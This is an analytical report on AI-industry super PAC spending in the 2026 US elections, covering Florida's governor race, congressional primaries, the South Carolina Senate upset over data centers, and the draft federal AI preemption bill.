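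Donalds's main rivals attacked him over data centers more than over rules for chatbots. Paul Renner, a former House speaker, accused him of "racing to turn Florida into the epicenter of AI infrastructure at any cost". Jay Collins, DeSantis's lieutenant governor, made opposition to data centers one of his signature issues, though the Miami Herald pointed out that some of his online supporters used AI to generate attack videos. Donalds had earlier said that "Florida should lead" on AI, but by July he was promising in an ad to stop data center developers who failed to protect "our pocketbooks or our people".

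### The results and the network's share in them

Donalds won the Republican primary on August 18 with 47.8 percent of the vote. Collins had 25.2 percent, the investor James Fishback 10.5 and Renner 8.5. DeSantis, who had declined to endorse anyone in the primary, later supported Donalds.

The network deserves very little credit for that win. Trump had endorsed Donalds in early 2025, a year before the network spent anything. Donalds led by 18, 25 and 39 points in three polls in February 2026, before American Mission Florida had any money. In an Emerson College poll at the end of March, when the ads had been running for several weeks, he had 46 percent, with 39 percent undecided. His final share was less than two points higher, so most of the undecided voters seem to have gone to other candidates. The ads may have helped him hold his support, but there is no sign that they increased it.

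The general election was much closer. On November 3 Donalds won 50.0 percent of the vote to 48.7 percent for David Jolly, a former Republican congressman running as a Democrat. The margin was about 105,000 votes out of more than eight million. Trump had carried the state by 13 points in 2024, and the last polls had put Donalds 4 to 6 points ahead (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*).

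A few million dollars of advertising could have decided a race that close, but the network's documented ads ran in the spring and summer and targeted Republican primary voters. Its support may also have lost Donalds votes. Data centers became one of the main issues of the autumn, when Jolly promised to pause construction of new ones (Saunders, 2026, *David Jolly, Byron Donalds turn AI data centers into Florida campaign battleground*). Money from AI investors made it easier to portray Donalds as the industry's candidate.

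The network avoided having a governor who had promised to halt data center construction. Its gain on state AI law is doubtful, because Donalds moved toward DeSantis's position after the money arrived. He is not known to have commented on state AI rules between his election and early December, so his latest known position is his promise to return to the bill in 2027.

Other governors have since given Donalds a precedent for combining the two views. In late November the National Governors Association called for a federal framework to address national risks and for states to protect consumers, workers and children, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Donalds sends the legislature a similar bill, it will have to pass the Florida House, which stopped DeSantis twice. Garrison, another candidate the network endorsed, was in line to succeed Perez as House speaker.

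## Primaries for safe seats in Congress, from Texas and Illinois to the August contests

The campaign against Alex Bores was Leading the Future's largest expense, but not a typical one. The network spent more than $24 million on primaries through the end of June 2026, according to CNBC. Of that, $8.1 million went against Bores, which leaves about $16 million for the 28 candidates the network supported, an average of a little under $600,000 each. Most of them were running for safe seats, and few of the ads for them mentioned AI.

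### Why primaries are a good place to spend

In November, voters who know nothing else about two candidates for Congress can usually choose between them by party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so a few weeks of television ads can make more difference.

The money also goes further in a primary. Suppose 60,000 people vote in a district's Republican primary and 300,000 vote in its general election. A super PAC with $600,000 can spend $10 per voter in the primary but only $2 per voter in November. If the primary is close, persuading 1,000 people could decide it, and in a safe district the winner will probably keep the seat for years.

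The Texas Tribune reported that retirements and a new map drawn by Republicans left many Texas House seats without an incumbent. In April the network pledged $1.5 million to candidates in three districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News called the districts reliably Republican but noted that each candidate faced primary challengers, so outside money could decide the outcome.

Duong (2026), of Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found that Leading the Future, like Fairshake, usually spent in the primary of the party likely to win the seat, often on candidates already likely to be nominated. Spending on favorites makes little sense if a group only wants to change who wins, but more if it also wants the winner's goodwill.

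### Chris Gober in Texas

Representative Michael McCaul decided to retire, leaving Texas's 10th District open. Chris Gober, an Austin attorney who had been chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, entered a crowded Republican primary. American Mission, the network's Republican arm, reported its first payment for him on December 12, 2025, nearly three months before the vote. Its four payments totaled $747,550, according to filings that Transformer collected.

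About half of that money, $372,000, paid to air a single ad across the district. In it, American Mission called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The ad came closest to mentioning AI when it cited his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". It did not mention that Gober might be asked to override the state's AI laws.

After the primary, the network's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, was similarly general, saying that Gober and two other winners would be "champions for innovation in Congress", according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Fox News was more specific, describing the candidates the network had helped in Texas and elsewhere as opponents of a patchwork of state AI rules.

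Gober won the nomination in March with more than half the vote, the share needed to avoid a runoff in Texas. American Mission had paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. The network spent about eleven times as much in Manhattan, but that was only about a fifth of the outside money there. The ads may well have helped Gober, although his connection to Musk would have given him, as a lawyer, other ways to reach donors and Trump supporters.

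Other Texas candidates wrote about AI on their websites even when American Mission's ads for them didn't mention it. Jessica Steinmann, who won in the 8th District, promised to cut regulations so that the United States would stay ahead of China. Jace Yarbrough, in the 32nd, wanted more energy production to power AI and told The Texas Tribune, "If we tie our own hands on energy, then that gives China the advantage." Both positions would please the industry, but neither makes clear whether the candidate thinks Congress should override state laws.

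Of the Texas candidates, Alex Mealer, a Republican in the 9th District, came closest to the network's position. She said she favored uniform national rules and would help turn the White House's AI framework into law. Yet the Republican arm of the network's rival, Public First, had spent about $234,000 supporting her before the March vote. As with Byron Donalds in Florida, it is hard to tell from her views which AI network was paying for the ads.

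### Two former members of Congress in Illinois

In the Illinois primaries later in March, the network supported two Democrats trying to return to Congress, Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd District and Melissa Bean in the 8th. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, reported two payments of $555,568 for each candidate on February 13. In March it spent another $278,000 on digital ads for Jackson. In total, it spent $1.43 million on Jackson and $1.14 million on Bean, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

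Duong found that the ads said both candidates had voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. That vote is popular with Democrats. The ads did not mention either candidate's position on a national AI law.

Bean defeated what Fox News called "several far-left opponents", while Jackson lost. The same committee had promoted both with the same message and had spent more on Jackson, so the size of its spending cannot explain the different results.

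Jackson's reputation may explain more of it. He is the son of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, and he resigned from Congress in 2012 and went to prison for spending campaign money on himself. Many voters had made up their minds about him long before Think Big bought ads. Gober was new to most voters, so American Mission could introduce him as it liked.

Rival AI money does not explain Jackson's defeat either. Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, reported spending $1 million against him, then amended every item to zero, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tally of campaign filings.

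### The other contests

The table lists the network's other main primaries by election date. The amounts come from Transformer, Citation Needed and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Those for Barr, Flint, McGowan, Moore and McKinney cover spending only up to May or June, so the final totals may be higher.

| Seat | Candidate | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann (R) | $511,000 | Won in March |
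| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Won in March |
| Texas 32nd | Jace Yarbrough (R) | $129,000 | Nominated when the runner-up withdrew |
| Georgia 1st | Jim Kingston (R) | $960,000 | Won in May without a runoff |
| Georgia 10th | Houston Gaines (R) | $262,000 | Won in May without a runoff |
| Kentucky Senate | Andy Barr (R) | $676,000 | Won in May, 64% to 28% |
| Oregon 4th | Val Hoyle (D) | $292,000 | Won in May with 78% |
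| Texas 19th | Tom Sell (R) | $579,000 | Won the May runoff, 66% to 34% |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | $877,000 | Won in June |
| Iowa 4th | Chris McGowan (R) | $35,000 | Won in June |
| New York 15th | Ritchie Torres (D) | $1.12 million | Won in June |
| Utah 1st | Ben McAdams (D) | $1.13 million | Won in June |
| Louisiana Senate | Julia Letlow (R) | $1.2 million | Won the June runoff |
| Alabama Senate | Barry Moore (R) | $330,000 | Won the runoff |
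| Arizona 1st | Thomas Feely (R) | $616,000 | Won in July |
| Washington 4th | Amanda McKinney (R) | $564,000 | Finished first of 11 in August |

The network divided the April pledge of $1.5 million unevenly. By late May it had spent $960,000 on Kingston and $877,000 on Flint, which together exceeded the pledge, but only $35,000 on McGowan. The money is more likely to have mattered in Kingston's race than in the other two, because Trump had endorsed the other two men but had not endorsed anyone in Kingston's district when the network made its pledge.

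The network was more cautious in Sell's race. It stayed out of the first round in March, when he won 40 percent of the vote, more than double any opponent's share. It then spent $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff, which he would probably have won anyway.

In the Senate races, the network sometimes contributed only a small part of the total. AI and crypto groups spent $13.7 million to help Moore in Alabama, by Duong's count. American Mission's $330,000 was less than 3 percent of that. In Louisiana, Letlow was already the favorite when the network announced its support. The incumbent, Bill Cassidy, had finished third in the first round after Trump campaigned to remove him, according to Fox News.

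Buckhout's North Carolina district was not clearly a safe seat. NBC News called it a swing district in February, while Axios counted it among the "red seats" in March because a new map had made it friendlier to Trump.

Washington's 4th District was open because Representative Dan Newhouse was retiring. American Mission bought its ads for McKinney, a Yakima County commissioner, almost two months before the August 4 primary. Washington lists all candidates for Congress on one primary ballot, and the top two advance whatever their party, as the University of Washington's *How Will the Primary Results Affect Washington’s Congressional Delegation?* (2026) explains. A safe Republican seat can therefore produce a November contest between two Republicans, which would have meant paying for a second campaign. McKinney, whom Trump had endorsed, finished first of eleven candidates, according to OPB's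 *Progressives and moderate Democrats both see wins in primary races* (2026). Her November opponent was John Duresky, a Democrat, News From The States reported.

### The count at the end of the primaries

In early July, CNBC counted 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, Jackson had lost, and two, probably Feely and McKinney, had yet to face voters. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows that American Mission bought its ads for Feely on June 24, four weeks before Arizona's primary. He was still running for the seat after the July vote, according to The Copper Courier, and McKinney advanced in August. That brings the record for these 28 candidates to 27 wins and one loss.

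Think Big backed more Democrats during the summer, including Representative Marilyn Strickland of Washington's 10th District, who advanced easily, as did most of the state's incumbents. Including her, the network had at least 28 successes in the primaries. This count leaves out Greg Stanton in Arizona, Jeremy Moss in Michigan, Jared Moskowitz in Florida and Daniel Koh in Massachusetts. Think Big spent nearly $2 million on these four. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed August 21, lists about $316,000 in mail and television ads for Koh.

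White's broader tally in *Election results* shows a similar pattern. It combines AI and crypto super PACs and covers 88 seats where they spent money in the primaries. The PACs got the result they wanted in 80 seats, failed in four and had mixed results in four. But only 72 percent of the money went to the winning side, because some of the largest sums were spent on losing campaigns, including the $13 million that Public First's Democratic arm spent on Bores.

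These success rates depend heavily on which candidates a group chooses. At least eight of the 13 Republicans in the table had Trump's endorsement, which is worth more in a Republican primary than half a million dollars of advertising. Eleven of the 16 Democrats Think Big supported in 2026 were sitting members of Congress, and they received about $5.9 million of the $10.6 million it spent supporting candidates.

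The two parties' lists therefore had partly different purposes. American Mission mainly supported newcomers seeking open House seats and House members running for the Senate, though it also helped Jay Obernolte, a California congressman already prominent in AI legislation. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" rather than change anyone's mind. He added that new members may have little influence, because super PACs do not decide who leads a committee.

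Incumbents already have that influence, and most of them would have won without help. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that AI groups generally support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. A group that needs votes from both parties may gain more from doing a senior Democrat a small favor than from helping to elect a new member. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf.

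### Why the ads left out AI

NBC News described American Mission's ads for Gober and Buckhout as "generic, biographical". In its ad for Steinmann, American Mission promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support law enforcement and make life more affordable. The network's ads generally used Trump to appeal to Republicans and health care to appeal to Illinois Democrats. In Manhattan, Think Big used immigration to attack Bores.

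Critics call this concealment. Television viewers cannot tell from names such as American Mission and Think Big that technology investors fund the committees, and the ads leave out the subject those investors want Congress to act on. The Tech Oversight Project collected the ads in an online library, *AI Super PACs* (2026), so that voters could see who was paying for them. Demand Progress launched a tracker of the network's races for the same reason. The group's AI policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, said the tracker would show people "which candidates the biggest AI Super PAC is buying", according to Common Dreams.

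Campaign strategists usually answer that ads have to address what voters care about. "I just am not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters," Kovacevich told Fortune. The network told Fox News that it wanted its candidates to be "defined early", which means giving voters a first impression of them before an opponent does. A thirty-second ad about federal preemption would do that poorly, since most viewers have never heard the term.

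This partly explains why the ads did not mention AI, but AI was also unpopular. In a March NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits. The Texas Tribune linked the omission to polls showing that most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities.

In May the network published a more encouraging poll, in which 52 percent of registered voters and 60 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a positive impact, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. The two polls asked different questions, and people can expect AI to do good and still worry about its risks. If the network thought Republican enthusiasm for AI would win votes, Republican primaries were the obvious place to use it, but American Mission mostly talked about other things.

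The charge of concealment fairly describes what viewers saw, but it is less fair to the network's finances, because super PACs must put their names on their ads and disclose their donors. NBC News found that Public First, on the other side, also avoided the subject of AI in its ads for Mealer and for Carlos De La Cruz, another Texas Republican.

The network gained allies in these primaries, but because of this omission the results are not evidence that voters wanted a national AI law. A Texan who voted for a "MAGA warrior" expressed no opinion about whether Congress should override state AI laws.

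### Calls to refuse the money

A super PAC's money never reaches the campaign, so a candidate can only disown the endorsement and ask the group to stop spending. Critics of the network mainly pressed Democrats to do this, since Democratic voters were more likely to object to its donors.

In early April the network endorsed five House Democrats: Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. A week later, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) called on all five to disavow the endorsement because "Trump's biggest backers in tech" were funding the network. The objection had a factual basis, since the Brockmans had given as much to Trump's super PAC as to Leading the Future.

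Clarke was the most surprising choice, because she had proposed new rules for AI systems that affect housing, employment and credit (Shaw 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*). But her bill would have created federal rules, which makes the endorsement less odd given the network's stated test. Think Big began advertising for her two months after the appeal to disavow it, and spent about $290,000 in all. Transformer's list of Think Big's spending through December 1 shows none for the other four. This is not good evidence that the appeal worked, since the network may never have planned to do more than endorse them.

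AI money gave some candidates' opponents an issue. In North Carolina's 4th District, Public First spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, and the progressive group Justice Democrats responded with a digital ad criticizing her for accepting the industry's support. She led by just over 1,000 votes after the first count and won the nomination. The money came from the network that wants stronger AI safeguards, so the ad suggests that some Democratic activists object to any AI company's involvement, whatever policy it supports.

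The same argument arose over Leading the Future's money in Utah's 1st District, a new Democratic seat in Salt Lake County created by a court-ordered map. Ben McAdams, a moderate former congressman, faced three opponents to his left: State Senator Nate Blouin, the technology policy advocate Liban Mohamed and the attorney Michael Farrell. Deseret News (2026) reported that McAdams's wealthy supporters became a central subject of the campaign. His campaign had raised about $2 million, and Think Big spent more than half that amount on ads for him.

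Blouin urged the other two challengers to withdraw so that progressives could unite behind him, but they stayed in the race. McAdams won the nomination. His victory does not show that Democrats were comfortable with the money, because three candidates competed for the votes of people who disliked his backers.

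## South Carolina and the November general election

After the June primaries, Leading the Future still had a large reserve, and Axios concluded from the July filings that the biggest spending might be still to come. But by October 26, eight days before the election, the network had put only $7.4 million into general election races, and its committees still held $34 million, Sataua reported. The network had spent more than $7.4 million in a single primary, against Alex Bores.

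Little changed in the last week. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's final figures of about $10 million for the general election, mostly in safe seats, and just over $20 million left. Reported ad spending does not fully explain why the reserve fell from $34 million to about $20 million. The $34 million figure comes from an October filing, so it misses some earlier payments, and the two figures may cover different committees.

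The federal records also have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of *The Intercept*'s analysis, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. When a super PAC reports paying a new company that hires others, the public may not learn who did the work. A watchdog group alleged that the practice broke FEC disclosure rules. The network did not respond to *The Intercept*.

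### How *The Intercept* counted

Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to competitive general election races. The analysis used FEC records of the groups' spending for and against candidates, and independent race ratings to decide which races were competitive. Raters usually place each race on a scale from "toss-up" to "solid" for one party. White's tracker of technology money, for example, counts races rated "toss-up" or "lean" as competitive.

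The 5 percent is a share of all direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides, including Public First's. That total includes the $50.7 million that the two main networks spent in the primaries, so almost any sum spent in the autumn would look small by comparison. It excludes issue ads by nonprofits such as Build American AI.

The 5 percent share also depends on how the raters classified South Carolina. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races over the whole cycle, so 5 percent is about $4 million. Yet one Senate candidate there, the Republican Darline Graham, had received $4.5 million in support from pro-AI groups by the end of October (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The analysis therefore probably left out at least part of that money, either because raters still favored the Republican or because some of the ads ran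 before the party chose its nominee. Including all of it would have raised the share, though most of the super PACs' money would still have gone to primaries and safe seats.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On this view, the network stayed out of close races because its help had become embarrassing to candidates. But it also had less to gain in those races than in primaries, and good reason to keep money in reserve.

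Fairshake, the crypto network, instead entered four competitive general election races and lost three of them, which cost $58.6 million, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Leading the Future saved a lot of money by being more cautious, but it made one large exception in South Carolina.

### How Darline Graham became the nominee

Lindsey Graham, a senator from South Carolina since 2003, won the Republican nomination for another term on June 9, 2026, and died on July 11. President Trump publicly recommended Graham's sister Darline, a commissioner at the state's Commission for the Blind, to replace him. Governor Henry McMaster appointed her on July 13 to serve the rest of her brother's term.

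Republicans still needed a nominee for the next six-year term, so the state held a special primary on August 11. Because no candidate won a majority, Graham and Representative Ralph Norman advanced to a runoff two weeks later. The State Board of Canvassers' *SBC Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the official primary result. Graham won the runoff with 52.5 percent of nearly 369,000 votes, according to News From The States' *A by-the-numbers look at Darline Graham's runoff win* (2026). The margin was about 18,000 votes.

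Trump endorsed Graham, and his super PAC spent $827,000 in support on the last day of the runoff campaign, according to ABC News' *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham on final day* (2026). The Brockmans were also donors to that super PAC, so some of their money may have helped Graham by a second route. A group funded by solar entrepreneurs and Silicon Valley investors spent another $1 million on the race, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*.

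Graham had almost no record on AI. *Newsweek* had scored other members of Congress on AI policy, but Rouhandeh wrote that Graham had been there too briefly to be scored. In a televised debate in August, however, she said, "We need to build data centers," while many Republicans were backing away from them. The remarks that drew attention to her were about building data centers, not the national AI law the network wanted.

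### Who paid for the ads

American Mission and Building the Future spent $4,801,981 supporting Graham, Sataua reported. No other competitive general election race drew as much AI industry money.

Accounts of Building the Future differ. Sataua calls it "a pro-data center super PAC" and does not include it among Leading the Future's arms. Stan describes both groups as linked to the network, and the announcement of Building the Future's creation supports this. In late August, Axios reported that Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, was launching the super PAC to support candidates who agreed with its agenda and oppose those who did not. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, described the nonprofit as a dark money group backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president.

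Building the Future is therefore part of the wider network through the nonprofit, rather than as one of the two party arms. Voters can look up who funded American Mission, but if Build American AI paid for the new super PAC, the original donors stay hidden.

Build American AI had said it would focus on issues rather than specific races for the time being, but about six weeks later its super PAC was buying election ads.

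The network was interested in the seat before Graham ran for it. Citation Needed recorded $924,286 in support for her brother, Lindsey Graham, from American Mission and a crypto group called Fellowship PAC. When the network began supporting her, forecasters expected Republicans to easily hold the seat, which the party had held since long before her brother won it. Spending a few hundred thousand dollars on a new senator with Trump's endorsement would have looked like the network's usual support for a likely winner.

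The race then tightened, and by October 28 a *New York Times*/Siena poll showed the candidates tied at 48 percent. In late September, Andrews's campaign had put the spending by "a pro-AI super PAC" at just over $1.1 million, which suggests that most of the $4.8 million was spent in the last five weeks of the race. The network seems to have thought it was defending a safe seat when it entered what became its most expensive close race.

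AI money was only part of Graham's outside help. In early October a Republican super PAC put $5 million into the race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* (2026), slightly more than the network spent in total. Trump also held a rally with her in Rock Hill five days before the election.

### "Data Center Darline"

Annie Andrews, a pediatrician and the Democratic nominee, linked Graham's remarks to the network's money in her attacks on him. Her campaign paid for a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), that showed a clip from the debate and also quoted Graham saying, "I just said I'm for data centers." Under the heading "Follow the money", it listed the super PAC's spending, named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors, and linked to the FEC records.

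Other Democrats took up the nickname. Government That Works PAC, which supported the party's Senate candidates, ran an ad claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". Rouhandeh reported that Andrews often repeated the phrase at campaign events.

The accusation was partly fair. Investors with a large stake in AI had paid for millions of dollars in ads supporting a candidate who wanted more data centers. But the super PACs were not funding the candidate's campaign itself, and nothing in the public record shows that Graham had promised to leave data centers unregulated.

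A weaker claim on the website is that Graham supported nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers "as one of her first acts as a Senator". One of the articles cited there is about Trump's budget law of July 2025, which Congress passed a year before she joined the Senate. She cannot have voted for that law, though the campaign may have meant a later bill.

The attack suited South Carolina, where data centers were already contested. Thirteen counties had passed moratoriums on them since January, six in September alone, according to *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026). In Spartanburg, residents had gone to court over a $2.8 billion computing center in a former Kohler factory. Republicans had taken up the subject too. In May, Rep. Nancy Mace's office said in a press release, *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers* (2026),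 that South Carolina was "not Big Tech's personal power grid".

The network's ads also gave Andrews new material. Each purchase appeared in FEC records, so her campaign could add it to the total. She could have used Graham's debate remarks anyway, but the spending let her suggest to voters why he had made them.

### The result in South Carolina

Andrews won with 1,044,001 votes (51.1 percent) to Graham's 952,191 (46.6 percent) in the final count. CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) called her win a "stunning upset". No Democrat had won a Senate race in the state since 1998, and Trump had carried it by 18 points in 2024.

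Other contests on the same ballot help to separate the state's general movement toward Democrats from Graham's own troubles.

| South Carolina contest, November 2026 | Republican | Democrat | Republican margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state | 53.0% | 47.0% | +6.0 |
| Governor | 51.6% | 47.1% | +4.5 |
| US House, all seven districts | 50.7% | 48.1% | +2.6 |
| US Senate | 46.6% | 51.1% | −4.5 |

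Republicans did much worse than Trump had in 2024, but they still won the governorship and most of the House vote. Graham's margin was 7 to 10 points worse than those of the other Republicans, and at least about 99,000 people who voted for the party's candidate for governor did not vote for her. The national mood gave her opponent a chance, but she lost the seat because of something specific to this race.

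Data centers are one possible explanation. Graham was also an appointee with little political experience, and her qualifications came under scrutiny throughout the campaign. Andrews attacked her as the choice of "Washington insiders", a charge that did not depend on AI money. In a statement to *Newsweek*, Andrews listed standing up to data centers alongside living costs, the war and health care. The vote totals cannot show which of these mattered most.

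### Montana, North Carolina and Florida

The network spent money on at least three other races that were close in November. The House race percentages come from counts on the morning after the election.

| Seat | Candidate the network backed | Reported amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.6% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 to $877,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
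| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 to $310,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

Less than half of the network's spending on House races was for the general election. American Mission spent heavily to support Flint before Montana's June primary, when observers considered the district reliably Republican. Flint won the nomination but conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag, in November.

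Sataua's figure for Flint, $590,428 for the whole cycle, is lower than the $877,000 that trackers had counted by late May. The FEC search behind the lower figure appears to omit the short-notice reports that super PACs file during a campaign, while the trackers may have counted some payments twice. The two amounts reported for Moskowitz may differ for a similar reason.

Buckhout's support also came from American Mission, which is affiliated with Leading the Future, not Public First. American Mission spent the $509,000 before her March primary. In November she lost to Representative Don Davis, the Democratic incumbent, by about three points.

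The two networks supported opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District. Leading the Future's Think Big supported Moskowitz, a sitting congressman, and spent at least some of that money on his August primary. Public First's Defending Our Values spent $857,426 on the challenger, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by five points, although the AI money against him was about three times the amount for him.

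Of the network's candidates in these four races, he was the only Democrat and the only winner. Public First had similar trouble with Republicans. Singer lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom it spent about $274,000 to support, won by more than six points. Stan, citing Sataua's tally of the closest races, wrote that most Republicans supported by either network lost.

### Data centers and the national swing

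By autumn, data centers had become the main AI issue in the campaign. They need a lot of electricity and water, and residents feared higher bills and the loss of farmland. In a Gallup poll cited by Rouhandeh, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their community. In a CNN poll in September, more than three quarters had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

*The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) described the dispute as "cutting across political parties and forging unexpected alliances". By early September, both parties had put millions of dollars into ads attacking data centers, according to *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026). A Republican who defended data centers, as Graham did, was therefore vulnerable on an issue where many Republican voters agreed with the opponent.

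On election day, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers, according to Stan. These results are stronger evidence than a poll because people were making actual decisions. But the results probably overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

Neither the polls nor the ballot measures tested support for preemption, the network's main aim. But the network itself had linked preemption to data centers through its nonprofit's data center campaign and the new super PAC. After that, its opponents had little reason to argue about preemption.

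Democrats won control of Congress, including eight Senate seats in states Trump had carried two years earlier. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes those victories partly to anger over data centers. The issue clearly worked for some Democrats, but Republicans also lost after moving away from the industry.

Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had welcomed data centers when he was lieutenant governor. In the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require, but he still lost to Sherrod Brown. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had paused new grid approvals for data centers and insisted that companies pay their own infrastructure costs. Build American AI praised this policy as the right balance, but Democrats still won the governorship.

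## The preemption bill in Congress

Leading the Future spent money on elections to get Congress to preempt state AI laws. The closest proposal in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4 to collect comments before formally introducing a bill. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models and put federal safety duties on the largest developers.

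Obernolte supported the 2025 attempt to pause state AI laws, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new bill, according to Bullock. Trahan, who had favored more oversight of AI companies, wrote that she decided to take part because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed many officials. In an opinion article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two sponsors wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

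Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The network had already helped two of the six. Its Republican arm, American Mission, had spent money to support Obernolte before California's June 2 primary, and the network had endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, in April. Neither fact shows that the network bought support for the draft. Obernolte favored preemption before the network existed, and the network's Democratic arm is not known to have spent anything on Subramanyam.

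### Duties for the largest developers

The safety duties would apply only to developers of "frontier models", which the draft defines, as New York does, as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides these developers by revenue. Those with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire outside auditors.

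The draft defines a catastrophic risk much as New York's amended act does. The definition covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and harm from a model that has escaped the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the texts and finds that most of these rules came from California, New York and Illinois. The largest change was to the audits. Illinois also requires them, but Bullock expects developers there to hire whichever auditor causes them the least trouble. The draft would allow only federally licensed auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license them and could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The first audit would be due within a year of the law's passage, then another every six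 months.

Auditors would check whether a company had followed its plan and whether the plan was adequate. For the plan to be adequate, the company must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test is loose, because an auditor who expected a model to transform medicine could accept a considerable risk.

It is also unclear what would happen after a bad audit. CAISI could penalize a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records, but Bullock found no clear power to make a developer fix the problems an auditor identified. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the system relies on private audits after training and gives no federal agency the power to block a release.

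The maximum fine under the draft is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a breach lasting a month could cost $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that state fines could still be higher in some cases, because officials might be able to count several violations in one day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules if they signed up to do so. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with the $15 million it was receiving, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

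The audit requirement and the preemption would both expire after three years, on the same day. Unless Congress renewed the requirement, developers would go through four or five rounds of audits. Trahan's office said the deadline for preemption would force Congress to return to the subject.

### Which state laws the draft would suspend

The bill would bar state and local governments for three years from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers what a developer does before releasing a model, from setting training goals to deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products. They would also keep their general laws, such as those on civil rights and privacy, and people could still sue over defective products.

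Andreessen Horowitz had proposed nearly the same division in December 2025, and the White House had done the same in March. The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

But the draft's federal duties would cover fewer companies than its ban on state laws. Only a few developers train models large enough to trigger the duties, while the ban would protect developers of models of any size. While the ban lasted, states could not add to the largest companies' federal duties, and no federal rule would replace the state rules that smaller developers no longer had to follow.

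California's AB 2013 requires developers of every size to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Trahan's office listed it among the laws the draft would override, and said startups and open-source developers should not have to comply. Andreessen Horowitz's argument about the burden on small companies is stronger against this law than against New York's RAISE Act, which exempts such companies from its main duties.

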